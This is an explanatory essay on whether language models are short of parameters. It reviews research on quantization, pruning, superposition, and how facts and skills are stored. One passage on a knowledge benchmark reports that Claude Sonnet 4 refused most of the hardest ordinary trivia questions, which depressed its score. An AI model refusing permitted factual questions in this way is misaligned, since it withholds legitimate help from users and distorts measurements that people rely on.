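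Ternary models can still perform well on demanding tasks. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) converted already trained models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters to ternary weights, using about 4 million tokens of text for each. The ternary version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, reached over 90% of the average score of BitNet b1.58 2B4T, the best earlier ternary reasoning model, on four mathematics and coding tasks. The conversion harmed small models more than large ones, and mixture-of-experts models more than dense models of comparable size. Using more text kept improving the results, and the gains did not level off, so the remaining damage is partly due to the small amount of text used.

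Without such adaptation, even 4-bit quantization can make a small recent model less accurate. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that loading Qwen3-4B in a 4-bit format cut its accuracy on the early steps of a reasoning task from 96.2% to 88.3%, roughly tripling its error rate.

### Pruning recent models

Recent small models also seem to lose performance sooner when researchers remove weights. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from several generations. The performance of OPT-30B and the first LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters stayed almost flat until 50–60% of their weights were gone, while that of Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini fell more steeply from the start. We would expect this if longer training makes better use of each weight. But the newer models are also several times smaller, and their developers used different data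 and training methods, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

How much pruning a recent model can tolerate also depends on the task. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) pruned the MLP layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and gave it 512 attempts at each programming problem. With 30% pruning, the model could still solve 97.5% as many problems as before on HumanEval+, a set of short exercises that it answers in about 270 tokens each. On the harder LiveCodeBench, where its answers average about 3,500 tokens, it could solve only 67.6% as many with 30% pruning, but 98% as many with 10%. A second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, could solve 94.4% as many problems as before on HumanEval+ and 59.2% as many on LiveCodeBench with 30% pruning. Removing whole experts from the Qwen model produced some exceptions to this pattern.

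An easy benchmark can therefore make a model seem to have 30% to spare when it doesn't. Long answers give a damaged model more chances to go wrong, and the damage can also keep it from finishing an answer. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed 5% to 35% of the neurons from Qwen models specialized in mathematics or code. Beyond 15–20%, the number of answers that never ended properly rose sharply.

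Retraining can recover much of the performance lost to pruning. *Small LLMs* (2026) removed half the weights from models including Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained them on 10 to 500 billion tokens. The pruned models did better than randomly initialized models of the same final size trained on the same number of tokens. This advantage narrowed with longer retraining and was much smaller when 62.5% or 75% of the weights were removed. The remaining weights therefore kept much of what the original models had learned, but pruning wasn't harmless, since the models needed billions of tokens of retraining.

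Some parameters may also be more useful during training than afterwards. *The Journey Matters* (2025) pruned networks of 58 to 468 million parameters during training, removing 20% to 80% of their weights. The networks were trained on more than ten times the compute-optimal amount of text. It found that one scaling law fits both pruned and unpruned networks if N is the average number of parameters over training. By this rule, a network that averages half of its original parameters and ends with a fifth of them should match an unpruned network two and a half times its final size. This would mean that the extra parameters helped it find a good solution but weren't needed to store it.

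### Rare knowledge that benchmarks miss

A compressed model may also have lost things that nobody tested. Common facts and skills dominate most benchmarks, and average loss gives little weight to a fact that comes up once in a billion tokens. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. A test of whether the models use such words would show no damage.

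The evidence is mixed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) analysed the internal activity of pruned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found that rarely active features survived better than common ones. However, it could match only 2–4% of features between models, and a rarely active feature isn't necessarily a rare fact.

Losing rare facts doesn't prove that the weights were full, either. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) quantized activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers, and tested each model on 2,000 trivia questions. Even with the best 4-bit setting, each model lost 139 to 164 answers that it had got right before, and gained only 44 to 58. The lost answers were mostly ones that few other models knew, and the odds of losing an answer fell by more than half for each additional model that knew it. Random noise of the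 same strength did even more harm. Rounding the activations doesn't change the stored weights, so the facts were still there, but the model could no longer retrieve them reliably.

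## Does superposition show that models are short of room?

A transformer can run short of room in its activations as well as in its weights. A layer's width, or number of dimensions, limits how many numbers it can pass on for each token. GPT-3's width is 12,288.

Researchers who study the insides of networks often describe a layer's activations as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a particular person, that corresponds to a direction in activation space. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than m features, some of them must overlap, which is called superposition.

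Superposition does not by itself show that a model is short of parameters. Features can share dimensions by accident rather than for lack of room, and a model that is short of dimensions may still have plenty of parameters.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a very small network to squeeze a list of n features into m numbers and then recover it. The input x gives the strength of each feature, from 0 to 1. A matrix W turns it into the m numbers h = Wx, and the same matrix turned on its side gives the reconstruction:

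x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable constant for each feature. Each feature's column in W can be drawn as an arrow in m dimensions. The entries of WᵀW measure how much the arrows overlap, and so how much each feature leaks into the outputs for the others. The loss is the squared error for each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is off (exactly zero).

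The team trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always on, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features, arranged in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Suppose the pentagon's arrows all have length 1 and b is zero. If only feature 1 is on, at full strength, its overlap with its two neighbours is cos 72°, or 0.31, and with the other two it is cos 144°, or −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values, which leaves a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. This leakage is called interference. Making the arrows 1.2 times as long and setting b to −0.45 would remove it, but a feature at half strength would then come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

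The pentagon works much worse when two features are on together. With the original arrows, turning on features 1 and 3 gives outputs of only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is off. Two or more features are on together in 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, but in 81% at 50% sparsity, where the pentagon would usually give wrong answers. Features can therefore share space with few errors only if they are rarely on.

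### The case for a shortage

In a larger version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns. The network had more features than it had room to represent.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network with too few dimensions should divide them up. They gave each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

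Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Each feature in the pentagon gets two fifths of a dimension. The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. When the loss is as low as possible, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't lower it further, so giving a little more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions must lower the loss by the same amount.

The problem has an exact solution for a simple network that adds up squares. A feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above a threshold λ, which rises as dimensions become scarcer. The network ignores the feature if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1), where k is larger for sparser features. Features in between share dimensions. For example, a feature that is on one time in 21, with two equal and opposite values, has a k of 21, so it shares dimensions if its importance is between λ/10 and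 λ. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

On this account, features share dimensions because the network could use more than it has, so a wider layer would lower the loss. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that trained toy models use nearly all of their capacity.

Language models seem to have far more features than dimensions. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites work that found about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who found them thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but twelve million features in a layer as wide as GPT-3's would mean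 nearly a thousand per dimension.

### Does interference explain the scaling laws?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that interference produces much of the loss that larger models remove. They used nearly the same toy model, with up to 10,240 features, most of them rare. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrank the arrows of rare features to almost nothing, while a reversed version, which pushed every arrow towards length 1, kept them all.

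With weak superposition, the loss came from the features the network left out, so it depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. Two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The loss is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width, m, should halve the loss. The experiments matched this prediction for very different patterns of feature frequency, although the loss fell even faster when a few features were much more common than the rest.

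The team then looked at four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used its row in the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into predictions, as its arrow. The squared overlaps between arrows fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). For the Chinchilla models, they calculated an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06.

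These exponents are close to 1, but neither margin of error includes 1. The Chinchilla figure comes from converting the parameter term of the scaling law into a law about width. The number of parameters in those models grows as m^2.52, so a model twice as wide has 5.7 times as many parameters. Formulas in terms of width and parameters describe the same training runs, so a good fit can't show whether the models were short of width or short of parameters.

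The evidence from the open models also concerns only tokens and the output matrix. Liu and colleagues expect the transformer layers to add a similar amount of loss, but they didn't measure it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what makes the loss fall in the whole network.

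The weight-decay experiments make it harder to judge how short of room a model is from its amount of superposition. Two toy networks with the same width and the same data had very different amounts of superposition when their weight decay differed. The one with less superposition had no more room than the other, but it had dropped the rare features, and its loss was higher. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate case in which features overlap and the network still leaves some out.

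### Sharing by accident

A neuron, a single number in a layer's activations, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is that the layer has fewer neurons than features. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that neurons can also become polysemantic when there are more than enough for each feature to have its own.

Their network resembles Elhage and colleagues' toy model, but has at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the size of its activations. The penalty makes each feature settle on one neuron, usually the one that happened to respond to it most strongly before training. With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same favourite. Half of the time, one feature pushes the neuron up and the other pushes it down. ReLU can then tell them apart, so sharing costs nothing and training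 has no reason to undo it. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/4m.

For 256 features, this predicts 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and 4 in a network with 4,096, or sixteen for every feature. The team trained networks across this range and found roughly the predicted numbers. Eliminating accidental sharing by adding neurons would take about as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

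In training, however, only one feature was on at a time. A commenter on the post predicted that the sharing would mostly disappear if features sometimes came on together, because sharing would then cause errors. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test this.

So a polysemantic neuron is poor evidence of a shortage. But if a layer really does represent twelve million features in thousands of dimensions, most of them have to overlap however training began, so accident can't explain all of the overlap. The case for scarcity therefore depends heavily on the number of features, which is uncertain.

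Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers choose the size of its dictionary and how many directions it may use at once. A larger dictionary may find rarer features, or it may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Researchers can't check the dictionary against a real model's true features, because no one knows what those are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that, for this reason, superposition can be measured exactly in toy models but not in real ones.

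Measures based on neurons have a similar problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in GPT-2 that detect particular words and found that 67% of them don't distinguish between a word's senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may seem to detect two unrelated things when it detects only the word. The paper concludes that the neurons flagged by common measures of polysemanticity are mostly word detectors of this kind.

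### Running out of dimensions or running out of parameters

GPT-3 had nearly enough storage for its training text. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, about four times its number of dimensions, so the tokens' vectors must overlap. Training it on a tenth of the text would have left it with storage to spare, but the vectors would still have had to overlap. Superposition among tokens therefore doesn't show that a model is short of storage.

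Superposition also eases a shortage of dimensions without general rules. The toy network that fits five features into two dimensions stores all five as separate items, with some noise, instead of learning a pattern that connects them. A network that can do this has less need to replace separate items with an algorithm.

Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, which connects dimensions to parameters. For example, the AND of two features is on when both are on, and one neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 features, giving every pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

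Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network can manage with far fewer if only a few features are on at a time. Each neuron watches a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are on. To find out whether a particular pair is on, the next layer averages all the neurons that watch both. Other features set off some of these neurons by mistake, but the average keeps the error small. For m features, the number of neurons needed grows only as about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. (The proof is about very large m, so it doesn't give a usable count for 1,000 features.)

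They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights very probably makes all these ANDs available to the next layer. The layer doesn't need to store anything about particular pairs, because "every pair" is, like the rule for modular addition, a short description of what to compute.

An arbitrary selection of pairs is more like the die-rolled table. Adler and Shavit proved that computing m′ features chosen this way takes at least on the order of m′ · log m′ bits of parameters, whatever the architecture. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most about n²/log n such features. It can represent far more features than that, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

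Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, reach a similar conclusion for whole networks. They describe how to pack many small networks into a large one when only a few of them are active at a time, and the number that fits depends on the large network's parameters rather than its neurons. (They later corrected some of the mathematics but say that the main conclusions hardly change.)

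The same kind of counting gives a rough estimate of how many parameters twelve million features might need. Suppose that each is the AND of two features from an earlier layer, which also has twelve million. Specifying which twelve million of the 72 trillion possible pairs to compute takes about 24 bits per feature, or 290 million bits in total. At the illustrative 3.6 bits per parameter, that is 80 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's. But if both layers had a thousand times as many features, that one step would need about 113 billion parameters. Real features probably depend on more than two others, so these figures are likely too low. On this estimate, the features found so far aren't evidence of a shortage of parameters, but the ones that researchers suspect they missed might be.

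A network can also be short of neurons while having more parameters than it needs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network of this kind that has to compute ANDs.

### Telling scarcity from accident

In ordinary transformers, a shortage of dimensions is hard to separate from a shortage of parameters, because widening a model adds both. At a width of 4,096, one more dimension adds about 98,000 weights to every layer. A fair test would keep the total number of parameters fixed by making the wider models shallower. Researchers would train several models at each width on the same data, from different random starts.

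If sharing is accidental, the features that share a neuron should differ from one random start to the next. Reducing the sharing should also barely change the loss, since accidental sharing persists only where it does little harm. If dimensions are scarce, much the same kinds of feature should share them every time. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while those that often occurred together tended to be at right angles. Scarcity also predicts that a wider layer should have less interference, represent features that the narrower one left out, and have a lower loss.

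The shallower models might do worse for other reasons, so the loss alone wouldn't settle the question. The 2026 survey suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the statistics of the features. A match between the predicted and measured changes would be much stronger evidence than a similar exponent.

Lecomte and colleagues suggest a way to undo accidental sharing, which could also be used to test a finished model. Researchers would duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the model's output stays the same, add a little noise and continue training. If each copy took over one of the old features and the loss stayed level, the sharing was probably accidental. If the loss fell by more than it did after adding the same number of weights elsewhere, the model was probably short of neurons. Researchers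 could show a shortage of parameters only if the loss fell when they added weights without adding neurons or widening the layers.

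## Is it facts or skills that fill the weights?

A shortage of parameters may affect some of what a model learns more than the rest. Suppose a model has to give the day of the week for any date in the next 500 years. There are about 183,000 dates, and each answer takes log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, so a table of the answers would take about 510,000 bits. A few lines of code would give the same answers. Suppose the model also has to give the founding years of universities. If a founding year could fall anywhere in a 500-year range, it takes about 9 bits, and no rule will produce it. A model that can't fit all the years has to lose some of them or store them less precisely.

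Replacing the weekday table with the rule would free enough space to store about 57,000 founding years. The compression argument depends on saved parameters having a use like this, and storing facts that can't be derived provides one. But once a model has a compact rule, dropping it would save almost nothing, so a shortage of parameters should show up as missing facts, with skills largely intact.

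A model short of parameters should lose the rarest facts first. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, one more parameter would shorten the code for those tokens by about 160 bits. At the illustrative 3.6 bits per parameter, storing a bit is worthwhile only if it saves a bit about 44 times in 15 trillion tokens. A common procedure easily saves that much, but the founding year of an obscure college may not.

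### Counting obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, measures how many such facts a model knows. Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200 using six models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model can answer it and the third can't. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier. The easiest questions ask for facts like the capital of Portugal. The hardest ask about little-known places and institutions, or the work of little-known computer scientists.

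Li then tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores between models. This relationship probably looks tighter than it is, because Li dropped questions that a smaller model in the ladder answered and a larger one missed.

Extra reasoning didn't help much. Across 30 pairs of models with and without a thinking mode, thinking raised the score by an average of 2.3 points, and the benefit disappeared in the hardest tier. We would expect this if the questions test facts that a model has either stored or not.

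For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This supports counting total parameters as storage, but the gap is partly an artefact. As *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) points out, most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which limits how much of the variation in scores active parameters can explain. The difference was much smaller in the first version of Li's paper, where size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.69 when based on active parameters and 1.49 when based on total parameters.

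Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. If the size needed for a given score had halved every 3.5 months, scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month. But the margin of error includes rises of up to 0.33 points a month, which would still cut the required size by nearly half each year. So the results rule out rapid progress in fitting facts into fewer parameters, but not slow progress.

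Developers have generally trained newer models of a given size on more text. If older models had missed these facts only because they saw them too rarely, the extra text should have taught newer models many of them. The flat trend therefore suggests that storage was the limit. But the extra text may have been code, mathematics and other material that seldom mentions obscure facts. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that training on the rarest knowledge would be worth the money.

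### How far to trust the measurements

The trend stayed flat when Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis. They allowed for differences between developers, left out thinking modes, and removed the open models that Li had used to sort the questions. Each time, it was within 0.4 points per month of zero.

Li's estimates of closed models' sizes did not hold up. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code didn't handle negative scores the way the paper described, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, though they don't trust that figure either. Li, the paper's only author, replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" and that AI agents had generated the paper,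 code and data in about four days. His revised version uses simpler scoring, leaves out 89 questions, and gives each estimate a 90% range from about a third of its value to three times its value.

Refusals also distort the scores, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. But Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model. If newer open models also refuse more often, this could hide a real gain in knowledge. The first version of the paper partly guards against that, because it also found a flat trend when it subtracted a point for every wrong answer, which favoured models that refused over models that guessed.

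A separate experiment supports the link between size, frequency and recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system checked whether the references existed and had the right details. For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references followed

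quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across all the models, and 74–94% within each of the four model families. On this formula, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic.

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by superposition, with more frequent facts leaving a stronger signal and larger models having less interference to obscure it. They acknowledge that the results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. A fixed amount of storage that fills up with the most common facts first would produce much the same pattern. Their measure also conflates how often a topic is mentioned with how many separate facts there are to learn about it, since a topic with more publications has more of both.

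How often text mentions a fact seems to matter more than how famous its subject is. For things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models in Li's study answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years. A page that mentions a famous bridge has to name it but rarely gives the year it opened.

### Skills keep getting smaller

Tests of skill show a very different trend. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

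density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need for the same benchmark score. The team measured 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density so far doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, matched or beat Mistral 7B, which came out about four months earlier, with roughly a third of the parameters.

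Li compared the two trends by estimating how much scores rise each month for models of the same size. The standard benchmark scores come from the developers themselves.

| Test | Main content | Models | Gain per month at the same size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions that require reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
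| MMLU | exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

If a model with 2.4 billion parameters can match the benchmark score of an older one with 7 billion, the older model didn't need all its parameters for the skills behind that score, even if it used every one of them. It must have used the extra parameters for something else, such as facts that the benchmarks don't test, or done the same work less efficiently.

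The same comparison weakens the claim that a shortage of parameters forces a network to find compact solutions. On Xiao and colleagues' trend, the best models with 2.4 billion parameters in September 2023 would have scored lower than MiniCPM did a few months later. MiniCPM had the same number of parameters, so something else must have made it better. Xiao and colleagues also found that pruning or distilling a model usually gives a smaller model with a lower density than the original, so developers don't seem to have achieved the improvement by shrinking finished models.

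The rate of improvement is less certain than its direction. The team's reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so effective sizes for large models are big extrapolations. The calculation also assumes that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, so a model that trains on 15 trillion will count as denser even if longer training is its only advantage. Sturb and LawrenceC similarly object that the trend could come from developers using more and more compute on small models. Popular benchmarks can also leak into training data, which raises scores without improving skill.

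### Removing weights and adding experts

Models released at different times differ in many ways, so a cleaner test is to shrink one model and see which abilities get worse. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* with four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters, two of them OPT models and two from Meta's first LLaMA series. They removed weights with Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT method, then compared how this affected recall of facts and in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt.

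The models had to answer some questions from memory and others from a passage in the prompt. In one set, the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one. The researchers also showed the models 32 number lists, each categorized by a hidden rule, and asked them to categorize a new list. The table gives the share of weights the researchers could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

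| Task | Where the answer comes from | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | memory | 30% |
| Questions from web searches (WebQuestions) | memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a passage | the passage, or memory | 50% |
| Google search questions with a passage | the passage, or memory | 60% |
| Questions with a made-up answer in the passage | the passage | 70% |
| Sorting by a linear rule | the examples | 60% |
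| Sorting by a small neural network | the examples | 60% |
| Sorting by a decision tree | the examples | 70% |

Smaller, unpruned models showed the same pattern. The OPT model with 13 billion parameters was more than 5% less accurate than the 30-billion model on questions answered from memory, but even the 6.7-billion model stayed within 5% of the 30-billion model on questions that came with a passage.

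Jin and colleagues conjecture that the space needed for facts grows with the number of independent facts, whereas one small, general mechanism could handle many kinds of in-context learning. The results fit this conjecture but don't show that facts had filled the weights. A 16-bit network with 30% of its weights removed still has room for several times more information than any measured capacity, so pruning probably destroyed facts that the remaining weights could have held. A fact that depends on a few particular weights may be easier to damage than a mechanism with backup copies elsewhere.

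Other skills are more fragile. In the pruning experiments described earlier, performance on hard programming problems and school mathematics fell much sooner, perhaps because those problems need longer answers than Jin and colleagues' tasks.

Adding parameters also seems to improve factual recall more than skills. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) concluded that adding experts to a mixture-of-experts network improves memorization more than reasoning. The extra experts add hardly any computation per token, so reasoning may be limited by computation rather than storage.

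Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and training text that gave the lowest loss on data testing each skill. The best split had more parameters for knowledge questions and more text for code. This is what we would expect if knowledge needs more storage, but it doesn't show that code needs little storage, because a skill could take up many parameters and also need a lot of training text.

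### Separating memory from shared machinery

If facts and skills are stored in different parts of the weights, we should be able to remove one and keep the other. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using the curvature of the loss. Changing the weights in a direction that many inputs depend on raises the average loss sharply, while the loss is nearly flat in a direction that matters for only one memorized passage. The researchers kept the directions with high average curvature and removed the flatter ones.

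The edited model recited much less of its training text but could still write sensible sentences. Given the opening of an advertisement, the original model produced "With historical records, you do", while the edited model completed the advertisement's question differently. A rival method made the model repeat the word "measure" over and over. The edited model could also continue a list of numbers that rose by ten, though it wrongly went from 008 to 019.

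Removing the flat directions harmed recall of facts, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied passage mostly survived. Arithmetic suffered along with the facts. People usually think of arithmetic as a skill, but these models seem to rely on specialized parts of the weights for it, as they do for facts. (Other evidence suggests that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics.)

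With its Engram tables, DeepSeek tries to separate facts from skills from the start by keeping some of the memory outside the main network. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes how they work. At each token, the model applies a fixed formula to the last two or three tokens to get row numbers in large tables. It then feeds those rows into a few of its layers, for example the 2nd and 15th of 36. A model could use this to look up a phrase like "New York City" instead of working out what the words mean together every time.

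In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers compared a 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with an Engram version derived from it. They trained both to the same loss, then tested them on long inputs. The Engram version did substantially better on every measure, including RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

Both models had about 27 billion parameters, so extra storage can't explain this. More likely, looking up phrases had been taking up attention and layers that the main network could use for other work. If so, moving facts out of the main network can improve skills even when the network already has enough parameters for those skills. DeepSeek later put about a quarter of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's parameters in lookup tables, because lookup can handle some of a language model's work with little compute.

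### Rare skills and common facts

Facts and skills are hard to distinguish. Writing a program takes reasoning, but the programmer also has to know the names of hundreds of library functions. Answering a trivia question takes the ability to understand the question as well as knowledge of a fact. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that no task isolates one ability completely, and Roberts and colleagues say the labels they gave their datasets are open to debate.

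Frequency may also explain much of the apparent difference between facts and skills. Most of the facts in these experiments are rare, while training constantly exercises the skill of finding an answer in a passage. Common facts are as robust as common skills. In Li's study, a tenfold increase in size raised scores by 30 points in the fourth tier but by only 7 in the first, because even very small models answered most of the first-tier questions correctly. In Michaud and colleagues' model of scaling, small networks lack the rarest skills, so rare skills may be as fragile as rare facts.

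A fairer experiment would compare facts and skills that come up equally often in training. If a shortage of parameters removed rare facts but not equally rare skills, that would be good evidence that skills are more compact. If it removed both, at least some skills are probably large collections of stored cases. Translating a little-used language would be a good test because it requires both grammar, where a few rules cover many sentences, and thousands of words that a model has to learn one by one.

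## When room runs out, does a network learn a reusable algorithm?

The compression argument predicts that a network can store its training examples one by one while it has room, but has to replace them with something shorter when the room runs out. Researchers can look for this switch by training small networks on more and more data until the data no longer fit, or by changing the size of the network.

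### Text that no longer fits

Morris and colleagues repeated their capacity experiments with web text instead of random tokens. They trained networks on sets of 64-token passages and tested them on new passages, again using a reference model to separate memorization from general knowledge.

On small training sets, memorization rose with the amount of text, as it had with random tokens. The networks were bad at predicting new text, and they got worse as the training set approached their capacity. Once the set exceeded that capacity, the loss on new text fell quickly. The turning point came at around 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the network. At the illustrative 2.6 bits per token, that many passages contain about 17 million bits, which would fill a network with 4.6 million parameters at 3.6 bits each.

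Memorization also fell after that point. With random tokens, it had levelled off instead, because the weights had nothing else to hold. So the text networks do seem to have given up details of particular passages and used the room for general patterns. (Fewer exposures per passage may again explain some of the fall.)

Morris and colleagues suggest, as "one theory", that this happens because a network that can no longer memorize examples individually has to share information between them, which leads to generalization. The experiment doesn't establish this, because when the training set grows, a smaller fraction of it fits in the weights, but it also contains more evidence about what English is like. Even a network with unlimited room would predict new text better after training on a million passages than on a thousand.

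### Double descent

Statisticians have long expected test error to fall as a model grows, then rise as it starts to fit the noise in its data. In double descent, the error falls a second time as the model keeps growing. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the pattern in 2019. Later that year, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed that it also occurs in modern deep networks, where a larger model or more data can increase test error near its peak.

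The peak comes where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. A straight line has two parameters, so it can pass through any two points with different x values. Suppose the true value is always 0, but someone measures 0 at x = 1 and mistakenly measures 0.1 at x = 1.1. The line through both points has a slope of 1, so it predicts 10 at x = 11. If the second measurement had been at x = 11 instead, the same mistake would have caused an error of only 0.1 there.

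The damage is so great in the first case because the two measurements have nearly the same x. Schaeffer explains that the data are most likely to have a direction with this little variation when there are about as many data points as parameters. Mistakes average out when there are many more points, and when there are many more parameters, training tends to find a less extreme solution among the many that fit the data. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes how test error keeps dropping as models grow far beyond what their data require.

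This causes two problems for the theory that networks generalize because they have run out of room. First, networks far larger than their data require also generalize well. Second, Morris and colleagues found the same peak with random tokens, where there is nothing general to learn. No network can average less than 11 bits of loss on new random tokens. A network that has memorized its training set presumably makes confident predictions about new sequences too, and its loss is far more than 11 bits when they are wrong. When the training set is too large to memorize, the network's predictions become less confident and its loss can fall back towards 11 bits. So a fall in test loss after the peak may only mean that the network makes fewer confident mistakes.

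### Storing examples, then features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) examines what a network stores on each side of the peak, using almost the same toy model as Elhage and colleagues. The model had to compress 10,000 features, about ten of which were on in each example, into two dimensions and then recover them. Each network trained on a fixed set of examples, whereas Elhage and colleagues had given theirs an endless supply of new ones.

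When the network was trained on few examples, the arrows for individual features showed no clear pattern, but the training examples formed a regular polygon when plotted in the two dimensions. The network had stored the examples themselves. With many thousands of examples, it instead stored five features, arranged in a pentagon. Test loss peaked at dataset sizes between these two cases.

In an extension published with the paper, Adam Jermyn tested two explanations for the switch. The first is that storing examples fails because weight decay keeps the weights too small to separate them. If so, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen earlier, but it made no difference. The second is that the network must be trained on a feature several times, in different combinations, before it can distinguish that feature from others. If so, the switch should depend on how often each feature appears.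 As this predicts, networks trained on data of very different sparsity all switched when each feature had appeared about ten times.

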